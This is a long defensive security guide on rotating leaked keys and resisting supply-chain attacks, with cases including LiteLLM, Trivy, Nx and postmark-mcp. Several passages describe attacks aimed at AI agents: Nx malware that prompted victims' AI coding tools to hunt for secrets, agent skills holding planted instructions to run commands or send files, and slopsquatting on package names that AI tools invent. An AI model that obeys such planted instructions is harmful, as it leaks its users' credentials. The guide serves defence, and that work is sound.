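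An operator that keeps credentials separate has fewer keys to replace after a possible leak. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* describes how Comet, which makes tools for AI developers, responded after attackers tampered with LiteLLM in March 2026. The company found two automated jobs that had installed a tampered version. Both held only test credentials, so no production keys were at risk. Comet also had every engineer, product manager and solutions engineer scan their computer, and found no tampered versions.

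Other companies may hold copies of a key too. Hosting services often store their customers' keys as environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. In *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*, Heaton (2026) counts six suppliers, including OpenCode and LiteLLM, that told customers about leaked secrets between 14 and 21 October. At Zeabur, a small hosting platform, an attacker read about 3.2 million environment variables from 321,810 accounts.

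Another host, Railway, told every customer to replace all their variables. Railway had encrypted the variables, but the attacker may have obtained some of them decrypted. A supplier's statement that stolen data was encrypted is therefore a weak reason to keep an old key.

### Choosing between downtime and exposure

Revoking a key immediately cuts off anyone who stole it, but also stops the agent until it has a replacement. If the provider allows two valid keys at the same time, the operator can instead create the new key, install it, check that the agent works, and then revoke the old one. This keeps the agent running, but a thief could keep using the old key until it is revoked, perhaps for half an hour.

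A rough calculation can help with the choice. The expected cost of waiting to revoke the key is the chance that someone is using it, multiplied by what they could take per hour and by the hours of delay. Suppose Jonas loses a laptop that held the model key, and thinks there is a 20% chance that whoever has it will use the key. If that person could take $2,000 a day, or about $83 an hour, waiting half an hour would cost about $8 on average. If the agent holds shares, half an hour without its model could easily cost more, so he should install the new key before revoking the old one.

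If the key was in public code, Jonas should assume that someone has it. The thief who ran up $82,000 in 48 hours spent about $1,700 an hour, so a half-hour delay at that rate would cost about $850. A $500 cap would limit the loss, but revoking the key at once is still better.

An hourly rate is misleading for the brokerage token, because a thief might sell every share within ten minutes. Even a 1% chance of losing $50,000 is an expected loss of $500. Jonas should revoke that token immediately and, if necessary, trade by hand on the brokerage's website. He should also immediately revoke any credential that can create other credentials, such as the gateway's master key, since a thief could use the delay to make new keys.

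Practice shortens the downtime from revoking first. If Ines and Jonas can replace the model key in five minutes, an emergency causes five minutes of downtime. A scheduled rotation is a good rehearsal, and it may also uncover a forgotten program that still uses the old key.

They should also consider what they would do if their host were unavailable. Railway paused all deployments while it investigated its breach, so some customers may have been unable to restart their programs with new keys. Those customers would have had to accept an outage or leave a possibly stolen key active.

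### Replacing several keys after a break-in

Installing the replacement key first is dangerous if the attacker can still read the place where the operator stores keys, because they can copy the new key too.

This may have happened at Trivy, Aqua Security's free security scanner. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's automated jobs and took a token with wide permissions. The team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials. According to Aqua Security, the replacement was incomplete, and the attackers kept access through credentials that still worked.

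On 19 March the attackers used that access to publish malicious releases. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names these releases as the likely origin of LiteLLM's own March compromise. The Trivy team contained the attack in about three hours. Three days later, the attackers were back in Aqua's systems, where they published two more malicious versions and made internal code public.

Trivy's security advisory, reproduced in the GCVE vulnerability database, adds a possible explanation for the incomplete replacement. The team took a few days to replace the credentials and didn't revoke them all at once, so an attacker with one working token could have stolen the new secrets during that time. The advisory presents this as a possibility, and Aqua Security's account is also consistent with a simpler mistake, such as leaving a credential off the list.

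After a break-in on the rented server, Ines and Jonas should revoke everything the attacker could have reached, and only then create replacements. Suppose they replaced the brokerage token at 10:00 but left the code-hosting token active until noon. A thief with the code-hosting token would have two hours to change the agent's program and copy the new brokerage token.

They should do the work from a computer that the attacker has not touched, and install the new keys only on a rebuilt server. This makes the outage longer, possibly a whole day, but if they replace the keys one by one, the attacker could steal the new ones too. Aqua Security eventually locked down all the automated jobs, service accounts and tokens in its open-source organisation, and hired an outside company to help investigate.

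### Confirming that the old key fails

After revoking the key, Jonas can check that it no longer works by using it to send a harmless request, such as one for the list of available models. The service should reject the key as invalid. If it doesn't, he may have revoked a different key with a similar name, or the service may take a few minutes to stop accepting a key that the console already lists as revoked. He should check that he revoked the right one, then try again later.

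He should send this request from an address that the provider normally allows. If he sends it from elsewhere, the provider may refuse it because of the address restriction, and he could mistake the refusal for proof that the key no longer works. He should not paste the key into a website that offers to check it.

The agent also needs testing after Jonas revokes the old key. If it stops working, it was still using that key, even if its settings appear to show otherwise. If it keeps working, the provider's usage page should show its calls under the new key.

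Revoking one credential may not affect others that a thief obtained with it:

| Leaked credential | What else to check and end |
|---|---|
| Password for the code-hosting site | Active sessions, tokens, connected apps, added passkeys |
| Code-hosting token | Changes to the program, new access keys, secrets that automated jobs can read |
| Gateway master key | Gateway keys that a thief may have issued, the stored model key |
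| Email token | Forwarding rules, other accounts whose passwords a thief could reset by email |
| Any key on the rented server | Login keys that a thief may have added to the server |

If Ines and Jonas cannot tell which of the gateway's keys are genuine, they should revoke all of them. With only one agent, replacing them would not take long.

### Reading the logs and recording completion

Ines and Jonas should revoke the key before reading the logs, since a thief could keep using it while they read. They should also copy the logs stored on the server before rebuilding it, because rebuilding will erase them. They should read from the day the key first leaked, which may be months before anyone noticed. The main things to look for are requests from unfamiliar addresses, activity while the agent was idle, and keys or login methods that neither of them added.

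Ines and Jonas should replace the old key even if the logs show nothing suspicious, because some services record little about each request and an attacker with enough access can delete records. They should compare the logs with records the attacker could not easily change, such as the brokerage's trade confirmations or the provider's bill.

The written record needs one row per credential. If Jonas revoked three credentials after a leak, it might look like this:

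| Credential | Revoked | Service refused old credential | Replacement working | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokerage token | 10:03 | 10:09 | 15:20 | Ines |
| Code-hosting token | 10:05 | 10:11 | 14:40 | Ines |
| Gateway master key | 10:08 | | | |

The gaps in the last row mean that nobody has checked whether the old master key still works. A single "keys replaced" entry would have hidden the missing check. Jonas should not close the task until Ines has seen the service refuse each old credential.

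Such a record could have helped Zeabur. According to Heaton, its administrator tokens never expired and had not changed since January 2024. The company overlooked them when it replaced its credentials after a breach in August 2026. In October an attacker used leaked internal credentials to break in again, and Zeabur is closing by the end of the year.

### How an unrevoked key led to the LiteLLM release of October 2026

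LiteLLM's October incident also began with an unfinished revocation. On 27 May, the company put a configuration file into a public repository, a store for a program's code and its history. The file contained the master key to its Agent Platform, an experimental system whose AI agents proposed code changes on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to Jensen and Wang, LiteLLM quickly noticed the mistake, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

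On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to get into the platform. The platform held an unrestricted GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The agents only needed permission to propose changes, but this token let the attacker control all of the company's code. GitHub normally asks an owner for another proof of identity before a sensitive change, but it doesn't ask when this type of token is used, because the owner has already passed MFA to get it.

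The attacker then looked for more credentials. At 22:11 UTC, according to The Hacker News, the attacker added code to two internal projects to make automated jobs send out secrets. This exposed the tokens of two engineers who could maintain the company's code. The attacker deleted the records of both jobs within minutes. The attacker also got into other internal systems and, according to Jensen and Wang, searched them mainly for keys to AI models.

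The deletion left traces, and the security company Socket uncovered the jobs and published its findings on 23 October in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026). If the affected company had received an alert about the unfamiliar jobs on 10 October, it would have had 11 days to replace the tokens before the supply chain attack.

On 21 October, the attacker turned to LiteLLM's release pipeline, the automated system that builds, signs and publishes its software. They wanted it to take code from a lookalike account, "Berri-AI", instead of LiteLLM's real account, "BerriAI". They first proposed the change in the normal way, but LiteLLM restricted who could approve it and they didn't get approval. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.

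The attacker still had to start a release and get it approved. Normally an authorised engineer started each release, and an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approved it. But the company had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that it could publish more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. Both tokens came from the same theft, so the approval was not an independent check.

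The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared at about 11:40 UTC (4:40 a.m. in California) on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. The version contained malware that stole credentials and could load further tools. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI blocked the package at 13:23. The packaged copies on Docker Hub, another public registry, stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

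LiteLLM then removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident the attacker had not reached. It also began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers, assuming the attacker had all of them.

At each step, one control might have broken the chain:

| Date | What happened | Control that could have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM published the master key | An automatic check that blocks files containing keys |
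| After 27 May | The key stayed valid | Revoking it and confirming that it failed |
| 10 October | The attacker entered the Agent Platform | A 90-day expiry date on the key |
| 10 October | The attacker took the owner's token | A service account token that could only propose changes |
| 10 October | The attacker took two engineers' tokens | Keeping personal tokens out of automated jobs |
| 21 October | The attacker redirected the pipeline | A restriction that the owner's token could not remove |
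| 21 October | The attacker started and approved the release | Approval from the physical device, under a rule that the owner's token could not change |

The controls in the first four rows are the most dependable, because each would have kept the owner's token out of the attacker's hands. The later ones are less certain, because without the engineers' tokens the attacker could still have tried to publish with the owner's token alone. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could also have relaxed or removed the approval rule, but they think the attacker used the engineers' tokens instead to leave fewer conspicuous entries in the logs. If LiteLLM had kept the physical device rule, the rule might have made the attack easier to notice without preventing it. Revoking the master key in May would probably have taken a few minutes.

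### Why the malicious release had a genuine signature

LiteLLM tightened its release process after the March compromise. Its *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) describes plans for short-lived publishing credentials and for Cosign, a tool that adds a digital signature to software so that users could verify that a release came from LiteLLM. The company expected this verification to protect users if someone published a release with stolen registry credentials or altered one after publication.

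In October the attacker did neither. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, so a user who checked the signature could have found it valid. The signature showed which pipeline produced the software, but not whether that pipeline had used the right code.

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October. Users then had to decide whether the new key was genuine. A week later the company published the new key's fingerprint, a short code that identifies it, and noted that GitHub now marked the key change as verified.

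On 15 November, LiteLLM announced that it had switched to keyless signing, in which the pipeline proves its identity to an outside service and gets a signing certificate that lasts only minutes. This leaves no permanent signing key to steal, but it would not by itself have stopped the October attack, since a hijacked pipeline can still prove its identity.

In November, LiteLLM also opened a private registry that gives customers fixes for the most severe flaws in the gateway's code before the fixes become public, and the security company Trail of Bits completed a review of the code. These changes should make the gateway safer, but the October attacker got in with a valid key rather than through a flaw in the code.

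### How long leaked keys stay valid and how soon thieves try them

The incidents of 2026 include several credentials that outlasted a leak or a theft by weeks or months:

| Organisation | Credential | How long it remained useful to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Published master key | 136 days from publication to the break-in |
| Zeabur | Administrator tokens missed in August | About six to eleven weeks until the next breach |
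| TiDB Cloud, a database service | Stolen service account credentials | 28 days of copying internal data |
| Trivy | Credentials missed on 1 March | 18 days until the malicious releases |

These four cases show that a leaked key can cause serious harm long after people have stopped thinking about the leak, so Ines and Jonas should not leave an old key active just because nothing bad has happened for three months. The cases do not show how long a typical leaked key lasts, because a key that someone revokes within an hour or that nobody misuses rarely makes the news.

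Thieves can also act much faster. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service, to see which AI models they could use, within about four and a half hours of the upload of a malicious version of LiteLLM. Wiz, a cloud security company, found about 49,000 downloads of that version, but the number of victims may be lower because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

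That would have been at about 16:10 UTC, less than three hours after PyPI blocked the package. An operator who had installed it and heard the news at that moment would have had to find and revoke every exposed cloud credential that afternoon, because someone might have used them by the next morning.

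## Installing and updating tool servers and libraries

People lost cloud credentials just by installing LiteLLM's October update, without clicking a link or leaving a key in public code. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack, because the attacker reaches victims by tampering with software they already trust. Ines and Jonas take the same risk whenever they add a tool server to the agent or update a library it uses.

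### How outside code reaches the agent's credentials

Developers publish code in bundles called packages on registries such as npm and PyPI. A package manager downloads and installs them, usually without restricting what they can do. If Jonas installs a package on the rented server under the account that runs the agent, the package's code can read every file that account can read, including the one with the gateway's master key.

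An npm package can include an install script, which runs during installation. A Python package can add a start-up file, which runs whenever any Python program starts. Other code runs only when a program calls it, such as code in a tool server that runs when the agent sends an email. Jonas could lose his keys to an install script or a start-up file even if he never uses the package he installed.

Installing a package can also install other packages it depends on. The developer Callum McMahon discovered the malware in LiteLLM in March 2026 while testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor. The plugin had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The programmer Willison cites a count of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM at the time. About 88% of them did not restrict the LiteLLM version enough to exclude the malicious releases.

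### How malicious code gets into a package

The simplest method is to publish a new package whose name matches or resembles a genuine one. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the registry receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and that most of its malware arrives in new packages. Some of these imitate a genuine name, while others rely on the attacker persuading people to install them. In a variant called slopsquatting, an AI coding tool recommends a package that does not exist, and an attacker registers the invented name. Jonas should therefore look up any package an AI tool suggests before installing it.

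An attacker can also take over a genuine publisher's account, as the npm phishers did with Junon's. In a September 2026 warning that Willison passed on, the Rust registry's security team described a more elaborate approach. Attackers invited well-known programmers to a video call about a job or project, then persuaded them to install a supposedly missing audio component.

A poisoned build tool is harder for the publisher to notice. Software projects use other people's programs to test and package their code, and these programs often run where the publishing keys are stored. If someone tampers with one of them, it can steal the keys even if the project's own code is sound.

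Finally, the rightful publisher of a harmless package can release a harmful update. Nobody has to steal anything, and users may have trusted the package for a long time.

Filippo Valsorda, whose survey Willison summarises, looked for the causes of 18 compromises of genuine projects in 2024 and 2025. Five began with phishing, about five with stolen long-lasting credentials and four with flaws in automated jobs. In three, a maintainer had handed control to someone who proved untrustworthy, and in one an attacker bought an expired web domain. Better login methods would have helped with the phishing but not with the handovers.

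### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that sends email for other programs. The company that owns it publishes a tool server for it on GitHub. According to the security company Koi, a developer with no connection to the owner copied that code and put it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. The first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent the developer a blind copy of every outgoing email.

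An agent using the tool would have received the usual confirmation that its message was sent, and the recipient could not see the extra address. Koi, which disclosed the problem on 25 September, calls it the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The developer did not answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm, but existing installations kept working and copying mail.

Koi estimated that the developer was receiving 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but acknowledges that this is guesswork. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, giving 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The package's recorded total was only 1,643 downloads, little more than one week's worth at Koi's rate, and this includes downloads of the 15 clean versions.

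If the 1,643 downloads were spread evenly over 16 versions, about 103 were of the malicious version, 1.0.16. Koi's other assumptions would then give about 21 active users and 200 to 1,000 stolen emails a day. Koi's figure requires nearly all the downloads to be of the malicious version, each by a different organisation. Some people who first installed a clean version may have updated later, so 103 could be too low. But automated systems also download new packages without using them, so the true number was probably well below Koi's estimate.

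A small number could still do a lot of harm, because programs often use services like Postmark to send password resets and invoices. If Ines and Jonas had used this tool server, the developer would have received the agent's research every morning.

### From the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM's March compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner whose makers had not fully replaced their credentials after an earlier break-in. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that on 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious release and redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in automated jobs. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* counts 75 of 76. Either way, only one label was left unchanged, so a project that requested an old, safe version by its label probably received the malicious code.

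LiteLLM used Trivy to scan its own software but had not pinned Trivy to a specific version. In its update after the attack, LiteLLM names two other causes: every step of its build ran in one shared environment, and that environment permanently held the keys for publishing releases. Trivy could therefore read the publishing keys, although it only needed to read code.

On 24 March, the attackers used the stolen PyPI key to upload LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both searched for cloud keys, server login keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. In 1.82.7, the malware ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8 also had a start-up file, so the malware could run even if nobody used LiteLLM.

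A programming mistake exposed the second version. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the start-up file launched another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and so on until McMahon's computer ran out of memory and he looked for the cause. After people began discussing the malware on GitHub, the attackers posted 88 junk comments from 73 accounts in 102 seconds, then used a maintainer's stolen account to close the discussion.

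Sources disagree about how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. Willison cites an analysis that counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Snyk says about three hours. PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads.

The 40-minute figure cannot be right. It would mean that PyPI blocked the versions by about 11:19, but PyPI received its first report at about 11:58, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. McMahon was also still able to download a fresh copy from PyPI to confirm the malware before he reported it. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), published by his employer, FutureSearch, added only at 12:30 that version 1.82.7 was malicious too. A later FutureSearch post puts the time from McMahon's first symptom to public disclosure at 72 minutes, which alone is longer than 40.

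PyPI carried out the block, so its figure of about two and a half hours is the most reliable. That puts the end at about 13:11, roughly half an hour before the time Snyk gives. A wider window is safer for deciding whether to replace keys, and LiteLLM told users to check every installation up to 16:00.

The malicious versions averaged about 780 downloads a minute, compared with about 1,700 for LiteLLM normally. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version automatically. As with the October release, the number of downloads probably overstates the number of victims. Corgea (2026) similarly cautions that the large set of secrets CloudSEK later linked to the wider campaign does not prove that every organisation named in it had installed LiteLLM, or that attackers managed to use every credential.

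### How the Nx malware used its victims' AI tools

Nx is a tool for building large software projects, with about six million installations a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to publish malicious versions of it on npm. *S1ngularity*, the company's own account, written by Strumpflohner, traces the theft to the title of a proposed code change.

Nx had an automated job that printed the title of each proposal. The job would run any command a stranger put in the title, and it had permission to change the project. The attacker used it to obtain a GitHub token, then used that token to run a tampered script in the publishing job and steal the npm token. Anyone with the npm token could publish directly, so the malicious versions did not pass through Nx's release pipeline.

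Socket, drawing on Nx's security advisory, dates the flawed job to 21 August, five days before the attack. According to the advisory text reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, the team removed the job from the main version of the project almost immediately after learning of the danger, a detail Strumpflohner leaves out. The team had good reason to think it had fixed the problem, but an outdated branch still contained the job, and the attacker aimed the proposal at that branch.

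The malware ran from an install script and searched the victim's computer for secrets. It also tried to get AI tools installed there, such as Claude and Gemini, to help. This is useful to an attacker because the tools may already have permission to read the victim's files, and because security software has more trouble recognising a request in plain English than familiar malicious code. The malware then uploaded what it found to public pages under the victim's GitHub account. BeyondMachines reports that researchers at Wiz found over 1,000 working GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files.

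Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* notes that an Nx extension for a popular code editor had installed the malicious versions automatically, so some victims received them without choosing to update Nx. About two days after the first theft, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private projects public.

Most of the packages were live for four hours, the figure Nx gives for all of them, but the advisory lists two as removed only by 6:20 the next morning, almost 12 hours after they were published.

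In 2026, attackers also published malicious agent skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular task. A malicious skill may contain no code, only an instruction to run a command or send a file somewhere, so software that scans for malicious code can easily miss it. Ines and Jonas should read all of a skill, including any scripts, before installing it, and keep their own copy so that the publisher cannot change it later.

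### Which controls would have worked

No control would have stopped all three attacks on packages:

| Control | postmark-mcp | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Nx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer dependencies | Yes, by calling Postmark directly | Yes, for anyone who did not need it | Yes, for anyone who did not need it |
| Exact versions with checksums | Until the next update | Until the next update | Until the next update |
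| No install scripts | No | No | Yes |
| Isolation | Only with a rule on recipients | Would have reduced the loss | Would have reduced the loss |
| Publishing without stored keys | No | Probably | Not by itself |
| Signed proof of origin | Only if users checked whose project it was | Only if users already expected it | Yes, if npm had required it |
| One-day update delay | No | Yes | Yes |

**Fewer dependencies.** In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of them a library for using Mistral's AI models. LiteLLM's gateway can use those models, but it was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs the library. Ines and Jonas could avoid an email dependency in the same way. Their agent only has to send a summary to two people, which takes a few lines of their own code.

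A **lock file** lists the exact version and checksum of every package, including indirect dependencies. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, was unaffected by the March attack because its builders had fixed the versions of its dependencies.

A list of version numbers without checksums is weaker, because a publisher or thief may be able to change what a version contains, as happened with the redirected Trivy labels. In July 2026 PyPI closed a similar gap by refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old. For components like Trivy's that run in automated jobs, PyPI recommends requesting code by its commit hash, an identifier calculated from the contents, because nobody can redirect it.

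Checksums do not show whether a file was safe in the first place. Snyk points out that version 1.82.8 would have passed a checksum check because the attackers published it with genuine credentials. Someone who updated their lock file that morning would have recorded the malicious version as the correct one.

Package managers can refuse to run install scripts, and the operator can make exceptions for the few packages that need them. Blocking these scripts would have stopped the Nx malware from running on installation, but it would not have affected either LiteLLM attack. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the October malware also ran at every Python start. PyPI describes the March malware as running on install. This is nearly true of 1.82.8, because Python's package manager is a Python program and would trigger the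 start-up file the next time it ran.

**Isolation.** An isolated program runs in a container with only the files, keys and network addresses it needs. If LiteLLM had run its scanner, Trivy, in a separate environment, the scanner would have had no publishing keys to steal. The company has since planned separate environments for security scans, publishing and two kinds of tests. Isolation helps less with the gateway, which needs the provider keys to work.

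A list of permitted addresses would have blocked the March malware, which sent its data to a lookalike domain registered the day before. It might not have stopped the Nx malware, which uploaded to GitHub, a site most developers' computers need to reach. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the stolen copies left through Postmark's own service. To stop that, Ines and Jonas would need a credential broker that looks inside each request and refuses to send email to anyone but themselves.

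**Publishing without stored keys.** People who publish packages can use trusted publishing, in which the release pipeline proves its identity to the registry and receives a short-lived token, much as an agent's server does with workload identity federation. With this method, LiteLLM would have had no permanent PyPI key for the poisoned scanner to find.

The Nx attacker could run a tampered script inside the publishing job, so the script might have been able to request a short-lived token. Nx adopted trusted publishing after the attack, but it also requires a person to approve each release with a second factor. These measures would not have helped with postmark-mcp, because its author was using his own account.

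### Why a valid signature is not enough

A signed proof of origin, often called provenance or an attestation, records which project and automated system produced a package. The Nx team knew the malicious versions had not come from its pipeline because they lacked the proof that its genuine releases had. But npm installed them anyway because it did not require the proof. Nx has since added a check for it to its own tools.

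Missing proof warns users only if they expect it. The March versions of LiteLLM went straight to PyPI, bypassing the company's usual process, but users had no reason to expect proof because LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only afterwards. Willison suggests a rougher check, seeing whether a new version on the registry has a matching release on the project's GitHub page. The March versions had none, and neither did the malicious versions of Axios, another widely used package, that appeared a week later.

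Both checks work only if the attacker bypassed the pipeline. In October, LiteLLM's own hijacked pipeline built and signed the malicious release, so the signature was valid.

Catching that would require comparing the package with the project's real source code. Google's OSS Rebuild does this for some popular packages, about 9,500 in July 2025 by Willison's count. It rebuilds each package from the public source and compares the result with the version on the registry. LiteLLM's October release would presumably have failed this check, because its code came from a lookalike account. But the comparison takes time, so it protects only people who have not yet installed the update.

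### Choosing an update delay

An update delay, also called a dependency cooldown, makes the package manager ignore any version younger than a set age, in the hope that someone else will find any malware first. Most of the main package managers now offer one. npm added its setting in February 2026, six months after the Nx attack, and Python's pip added a rolling delay in April, a month after the attack on LiteLLM.

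The delay has to outlast the period in which a malicious version is available:

| Malicious release | Time available |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October 2026, on PyPI | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx, a PyPI package hit by the same group on 27 March | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Nx | About 4 hours, or 12 for two packages |
| postmark-mcp | 8 days |

Waiting one day before installing would have been enough to avoid all of these malicious releases except postmark-mcp. Suppose a server had fetched the newest LiteLLM once a day at a random time throughout 2026. It would have had about an 11% chance of installing a malicious version in March and 7% in October, or 17% for at least one of them. A one-day delay would have reduced this to zero. LiteLLM could also have protected itself by waiting a day to install new Trivy releases, since Trivy's makers contained the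 malicious ones of 19 March in about three hours.

A seven-day wait would have been slightly too short for postmark-mcp, because version 1.0.16 would have become installable on 24 September, a day before Koi's disclosure. Koi says its system detected the change immediately, but users learned of it only eight days later. LiteLLM is installed 15 to 20 million times a week by PyPI's count, so people soon notice a fault in it. A tool server with 1,643 downloads may go unexamined for much longer, so it makes sense to wait longer before updating one.

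The table covers only attacks that somebody discovered, so it probably makes delays look more effective than they are. Malware written to stay inactive for a month would outlast any of these delays. A delay also relies on other people to find the malware first. McMahon found the March malware because he installed it within minutes of its release and it crashed his computer. If everyone waited, finding malware would be left to the companies and volunteers who scan new releases, though they already report a good deal of it.

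The main objection to a delay is that it also holds back security fixes. In April 2026, LiteLLM fixed a flaw that let anyone with network access to the gateway read its database, including the provider keys, without logging in. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports that the security company Sysdig saw the first attack 36 hours and 7 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's global database. The attacker went directly to the three tables that hold keys and settings. Sysdig did not see anyone use stolen keys afterwards.

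The 36 hours make the case against delays look stronger than it is, because the fix was older than the global advisory. Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208* dates it to 19 April. LiteLLM published its own advisory the next day, the global database listed it on 24 April, and the first attack came at 04:24 UTC on 26 April:

| Update delay | Fix installable from | Time left before the first attack |
|---|---|---|
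| None | 19 April | About 7 days |
| One day | 20 April | About 6 days |
| Three days | 22 April | About 4 days |
| Seven days | 26 April | A few hours at most |

A delay of one or three days would have done no harm here, even for someone who first heard of the flaw on 24 April. Seven days could have left the gateway open to attack. Pinning the version and never revisiting it would have been worse. After the March compromise, LiteLLM and Snyk told users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until a clean release was out. That was sound advice at the time, but 1.82.6 contains the flaw that attackers began to exploit a month later.

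Users may have less time to patch other flaws. When LiteLLM (2026) announced its private registry in October, it explained that attackers with AI agents can immediately use a public fix to work out how to exploit the flaw it repairs. The company also expected to release a series of fixes over three to four weeks after Trail of Bits' review, so its users need a way to install urgent updates quickly.

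PyPI notes that two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security fixes by default. The exception should require an advisory from a source other than the package itself, such as GitHub's database. Otherwise an attacker could get past the delay by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix. The operator should also install the fixed version listed in the advisory, which may be several days old, rather than the newest one.

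A fix is more urgent when an attacker can reach the flaw. If the gateway accepts connections only from the agent on the same server, a stranger on the internet cannot exploit the April flaw directly, and Ines and Jonas could safely take a day to read about the update. If the gateway is open to the internet, they should install the fix at once. Clark advises treating any gateway that was exposed while vulnerable as compromised and replacing all its keys, even without proof of theft.

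### A routine for installing and updating

A three-day delay would suit the agent's widely used libraries. It is much longer than the attacks that lasted hours, and it covers a weekend, when fewer people are checking. A 14-day delay would be more sensible for tool servers from small publishers. Ines and Jonas should set the delay system-wide on the server and both laptops, so that it also applies when a plugin installs something in the background.

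Before adding a new tool server or library, they should:

1. Decide whether the agent needs it, or whether a few lines of their own code would do.
2. Follow the link from the service's own website. Searching npm for Postmark's tool server would have led to the impostor, which had the right name.
3. Install it with scripts turned off, in a container that holds no keys except the ones it needs.
4. Record the exact version and checksum in the lock file, and add any new key to the inventory.

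Once a week, one of them should look at the available updates and install those that have passed the delay. For a small tool server, they should compare the new code with the old. Anyone who had compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp would have seen a single new line with a stranger's email address in it. Comparing the code is impractical for something the size of LiteLLM, so there they have to rely on the delay and on other people's checks.

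They should also subscribe both of their addresses to security advisories for the gateway and the tool servers, because a faster route for fixes only helps if someone reads the warning. Editor extensions and other programs that update themselves need the same attention, because a lock file does not control them.

Anyone who discovers they have installed a malicious version should revoke every key the machine could reach and rebuild the machine from scratch, even if they never used the package. Removing the package is not enough. The March malware also installed a separate program that checked every five minutes for further instructions and would have survived an update to a clean version of LiteLLM.

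## Protecting the computers that hold the keys

Ines and Jonas run the agent on a rented server but manage it from two laptops. Each laptop has a browser logged in to several accounts, a login key for the server and probably some old files its owner has forgotten. Malware on either laptop could copy all of this, and the thief could then log in to the server as well.

### What an infostealer finds

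An infostealer normally runs with the rights of the person who opened it, so it can read most of what that person can. It searches the places where common programs keep their secrets and sends what it finds to the attacker. On a developer's laptop it might find:

| What the infostealer copies | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|
| API keys in configuration files | Use the service until someone revokes the key |
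| Session tokens in the browser | Open the owner's accounts without a password or MFA |
| Tokens saved by AI coding tools | Run models on the owner's account, and perhaps reach linked code |
| Tool server settings | Use any keys in them for email, databases or trading |
| Saved conversations with AI tools | Read source code, pasted passwords and unfinished work |

The last three rows are fairly new. Rubín explains in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* that AI coding tools often keep tokens on the computer so developers don't have to log in every time. Some of these are refresh tokens, which a thief may be able to exchange for new access tokens after the old ones expire. The saved conversations can also help the thief decide what to steal next, because they may reveal what the victim is working on and which systems the tools can reach.

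Aoki, an infostealer that first appeared in 2026, takes these files. Early versions targeted browsers, password managers and cryptocurrency wallets. According to *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026), the security company Symantec found on 15 October that the newest version copies settings and login data for Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. It also copies Amazon cloud credentials and tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini and two other coding assistants. Symantec does not know who is behind Aoki, but the malware's targeting of cryptocurrency suggests that they want money.

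Eight days later, *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) described an infostealer that the security company Check Point calls Aokigahara. It has much the same targets and may be the same malware, but the similar name does not prove it.

Symantec concludes that thieves now value AI credentials as highly as payment cards. Aoki's list of targets is weak evidence for this, because adding a target takes an attacker very little effort. According to Rubín, many infostealers download their search instructions, so the attacker can add a newly popular AI tool without rebuilding the malware. Already infected computers will then search for that tool's files too.

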